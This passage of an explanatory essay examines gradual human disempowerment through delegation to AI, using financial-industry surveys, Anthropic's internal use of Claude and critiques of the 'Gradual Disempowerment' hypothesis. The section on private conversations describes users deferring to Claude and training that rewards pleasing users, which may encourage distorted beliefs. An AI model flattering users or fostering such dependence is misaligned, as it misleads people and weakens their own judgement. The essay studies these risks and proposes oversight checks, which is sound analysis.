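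Other surveys give very different impressions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52 percent of financial firms were adopting AI agents, though more than half of these were still running pilots. CIO Dive reports a June 2026 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 percent of those firms gave the agents autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), an earlier round of the British survey, counted uses of AI instead of firms. It found that 55 percent of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous.

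| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | Uses of AI that decide with full autonomy | 2% |
| Bank of England, 2026 | Firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026 | Firms using agents beyond the pilot stage | 23% |
| Bank of England, 2026 | Firms with agents that act within set rules | 46% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | Firms whose agents have autonomy | About 58% |

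Much of the gap between 2 and 58 percent probably comes from differences in how the surveys defined autonomy. An agent that files documents without asking might count as autonomous in one survey but not in another. Autonomous use in Britain may also have changed between 2024 and 2026 even though both figures were 2 percent, because the earlier survey counted uses and the later one counted firms. A firm with one autonomous agent and 50 supervised ones would count as 51 uses in the first survey and one firm in the second.

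The firms also reported on themselves, and those answering their own regulator had a reason to sound careful. More importantly, these surveys mostly measured formal authority and did not record how often people rejected an agent's proposals. If an employee approves every action an agent proposes, the firm can still truthfully report that a person decides.

### How AI companies use their own models

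Companies that build AI have gone further. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the estimate depends partly on the judgement of the systems it describes.

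Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had at difficult moments in real research projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next experiment is the kind of decision that analysts kept when models took over narrower tasks.

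Anthropic examined about 400,000 coding sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that people still made most of the decisions about what to build, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to build it. This division resembles the one between a club's owner, who wants to win, and the analysts who work out how to do it.

People also supervise Claude differently as they get used to it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that uninterrupted work in the longest coding sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to leave Claude alone. Experienced users more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving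 every action to watching and stepping in, which can be a sensible way to supervise a good system but gets harder as the work gets longer and more difficult to follow.

### Deference in private conversations

People also hand decisions to AI in their personal lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that rated them without showing researchers the raw text. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that was not really their own, or act against their own values. In some of these, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send Claude's messages word for word.

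Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a user might come away with a badly distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but that could still mean as many as 100,000 in every 100 million. These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually could not see what users did afterwards. They did find some users who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me."

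Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data come from conversations that users chose to rate, so the trend could partly reflect a change in who gave feedback. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its AI to please users in the short run may therefore encourage the behaviour, much as the European bank's practice of paying loan officers for volume encouraged them to alter applications.

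Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that relying on AI is not disempowering in itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS has lost a skill but can still get where they want to go. By the same standard, a loan officer who follows an accurate score has not necessarily lost anything that matters to her.

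The study also suggests an intermediate stage much like what happened in baseball. People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If those who defer to AI get more done, their rivals may feel pressure to defer too, even when the results reflect the rivals' own values less.

### Would people resist?

The most developed criticism of the hypothesis is that it treats people as passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues', every effect strengthens the next and nothing counteracts them. People have organized against technologies that threatened them before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters recently went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers whom AI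 threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the textile workers were.

Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so people might lose influence in one place and keep it in another.

Baseball and finance give this view some support. San Francisco's resistance to dugout pitch-calling worked, and players helped persuade the league to choose ball-strike challenges over full automation. European borrowers have more rights against a credit score than American borrowers do. But resistance seems to have worked best for people with unusual standing or an organization behind them. The scouts who lost their jobs could sue, and those who remained could complain in an anonymous survey, but neither restored their say over whom to draft.

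Differences between countries can also weaken protections. American regulators' concern for their banks' competitiveness suggests that a country keeping people in charge may face the same pressure as a club that refuses to use analytics.

Jedlička's own argument about lock-in also supports Kulveit and colleagues. Early choices can be very hard to undo, as with the width of railway tracks, which Britain settled by law in 1846. The 620 credit score threshold also long outlasted its original purpose. The alternative Jedlička describes makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not make the future safer. It includes serious conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has displaced, perhaps set off by the mere expectation of advanced AI.

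### Would owners and the law keep control?

Other critics think people would keep control through ownership. Baseball owners kept control and lost nothing when authority passed from managers to analysts. They could still dismiss anyone, and they gained from better decisions. People who owned the companies that used AI might benefit in the same way. Douglas's list of objections to the original paper includes the idea that people could keep pace with AI much as an investor keeps pace with the stock market by buying an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large company.

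One difficulty is that people have to live on some of their returns. Suppose everyone earns 10 percent a year, but people spend three points of it while AI-run organizations reinvest everything. After 25 years, people's wealth has grown more than fivefold but halved relative to the organizations' wealth. Much of the dispute is about whether this relative decline matters. Some critics reply that the economy will grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. That would be enough for people to afford goods that get cheaper, but it would help less with land or political influence, which depend more on relative wealth.

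Most people also have few investments, so an economy that rewarded owners could leave them with little. Governments could redistribute the gains if citizens still had enough influence to make them. Douglas notes that attempts to model the future often assume property rights will hold, but expects that by default those rights will not protect human influence. That is a prediction, and neither baseball nor finance offers a case of a model taking over owners' legal rights.

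The two histories show that owners can keep formal authority without knowing enough to use it well. A baseball owner can judge a general manager by wins, but cannot easily tell whether one trade was wise. An index-fund investor knows even less about the companies in the fund. If both a company's executives and the investor's adviser rely on AI, the investor is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, who can refuse a proposal but has no good reason to.

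Kulveit and colleagues think that AI systems which faithfully do what people want would not be enough to solve these problems, because a system can serve its user well while the wider result is bad. The German banks' risk models, for example, served the banks by reducing the capital they had to hold, and making the models serve the banks more faithfully would not have helped the public.

### Does delegation matter if people can reverse it?

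*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating decisions does not in itself disempower people, as long as they can still make effective decisions, replace the AI system and change the institutions that use it. By the paper's definition, disempowerment is permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it, and anyone who predicts this has to explain why each way of reversing it would fail.

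Three cases support this view. The small-business lender in Zhejiang gave its loan decisions back to people, JPMorgan returned to its old risk model, and baseball clubs finished the 2026 season without AI advice in the dugout.

However, all of these organizations still had people who remembered how to do the work, or an older method to go back to. The Zhejiang lender had left the decisions to AI for only about three years. It might have found the change much harder after 20 years, when few of its staff would ever have judged a borrower without AI.

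*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions that stop using human judgement eventually lose the ability to restore it. In a simulation, the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. These numbers come from the simulation's assumptions, not from data on real institutions. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet followed an organization long enough to see when reversal becomes impractical.

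Some informed readers also find the hypothesis hard to pin down. One commenter on Douglas's post wrote that they could not form a picture of gradual disempowerment that both made sense to them and matched the paper's claims. A clearer account would identify which losses of authority, in which institutions, would be evidence for the hypothesis. Douglas has called for such indicators, and few exist.

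### Which checks could carry over?

The checks that lasted best in baseball and finance usually came from someone outside the competition. For AI, such a rule-maker would need power over all the important competitors. Major League Baseball can bind 30 clubs with a memo, but no body has similar power over AI companies, or over banks in every country. National regulators can still do a lot. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen to markets when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). No single bank could remove this risk by controlling its own agents.

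A regulator also has to understand what it regulates. In the Cambridge survey, 48 percent of financial regulators were only exploring AI or not using it, while 40 percent of firms had reached an advanced stage. Regulators most often wanted to hold the financial firm responsible when AI caused harm, but only 18 percent of firms agreed. Someone will have to settle who is responsible before a failure, because a firm that can blame its supplier has less reason to check the system.

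Douglas thinks rules that slow the loss of human influence are crucial in the short term but will fail in the long term. The weakening of the 2011 guidance on bank models gives this view some support, but the US still requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, which counts against it.

People also need a measure of results that does not come from the AI or the company selling it. Baseball teams have the standings, but 76 percent of the large financial institutions in the Cambridge survey found it difficult to measure AI's value to them. 凤凰网 reports that in the British survey, only 24 percent of firms said they deeply understood the AI systems they got from other companies, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

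The random draw in the car-loan experiment suggests a better method, which is to keep sending a small random share of cases to people. The organization would then know whether the AI was still better, and its staff would stay in practice. This works for loans, where the results arrive within a few years and are easy to count. It would be much less useful for a decision that an organization makes once, such as a merger.

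Finally, people need the practical ability to stop the system and manage without it, which Knight Capital's staff lacked. For AI, that would require trained staff, a slower method that still works, and occasional practice in using it. It may also require a choice of suppliers. In the British survey, other companies supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35 percent in 2024. Three providers accounted for 79 percent of firms' cloud and computing arrangements. If a bank drops one AI product, the replacement may depend on the same provider.

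Competing firms will tend to spend too little on trained backup teams for their AI systems. Suppose a team costs a bank $2 million a year, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that the bank's AI will fail badly. Without the team, a failure would cost the bank $100 million and cost its customers and other banks another $300 million. The team saves the bank an average of only $1 million a year, so the bank has a reason to dismiss it. Counting everyone's losses, the team saves an average of $4 million a year, twice its cost, but the bank will probably keep it only if a regulator insists.
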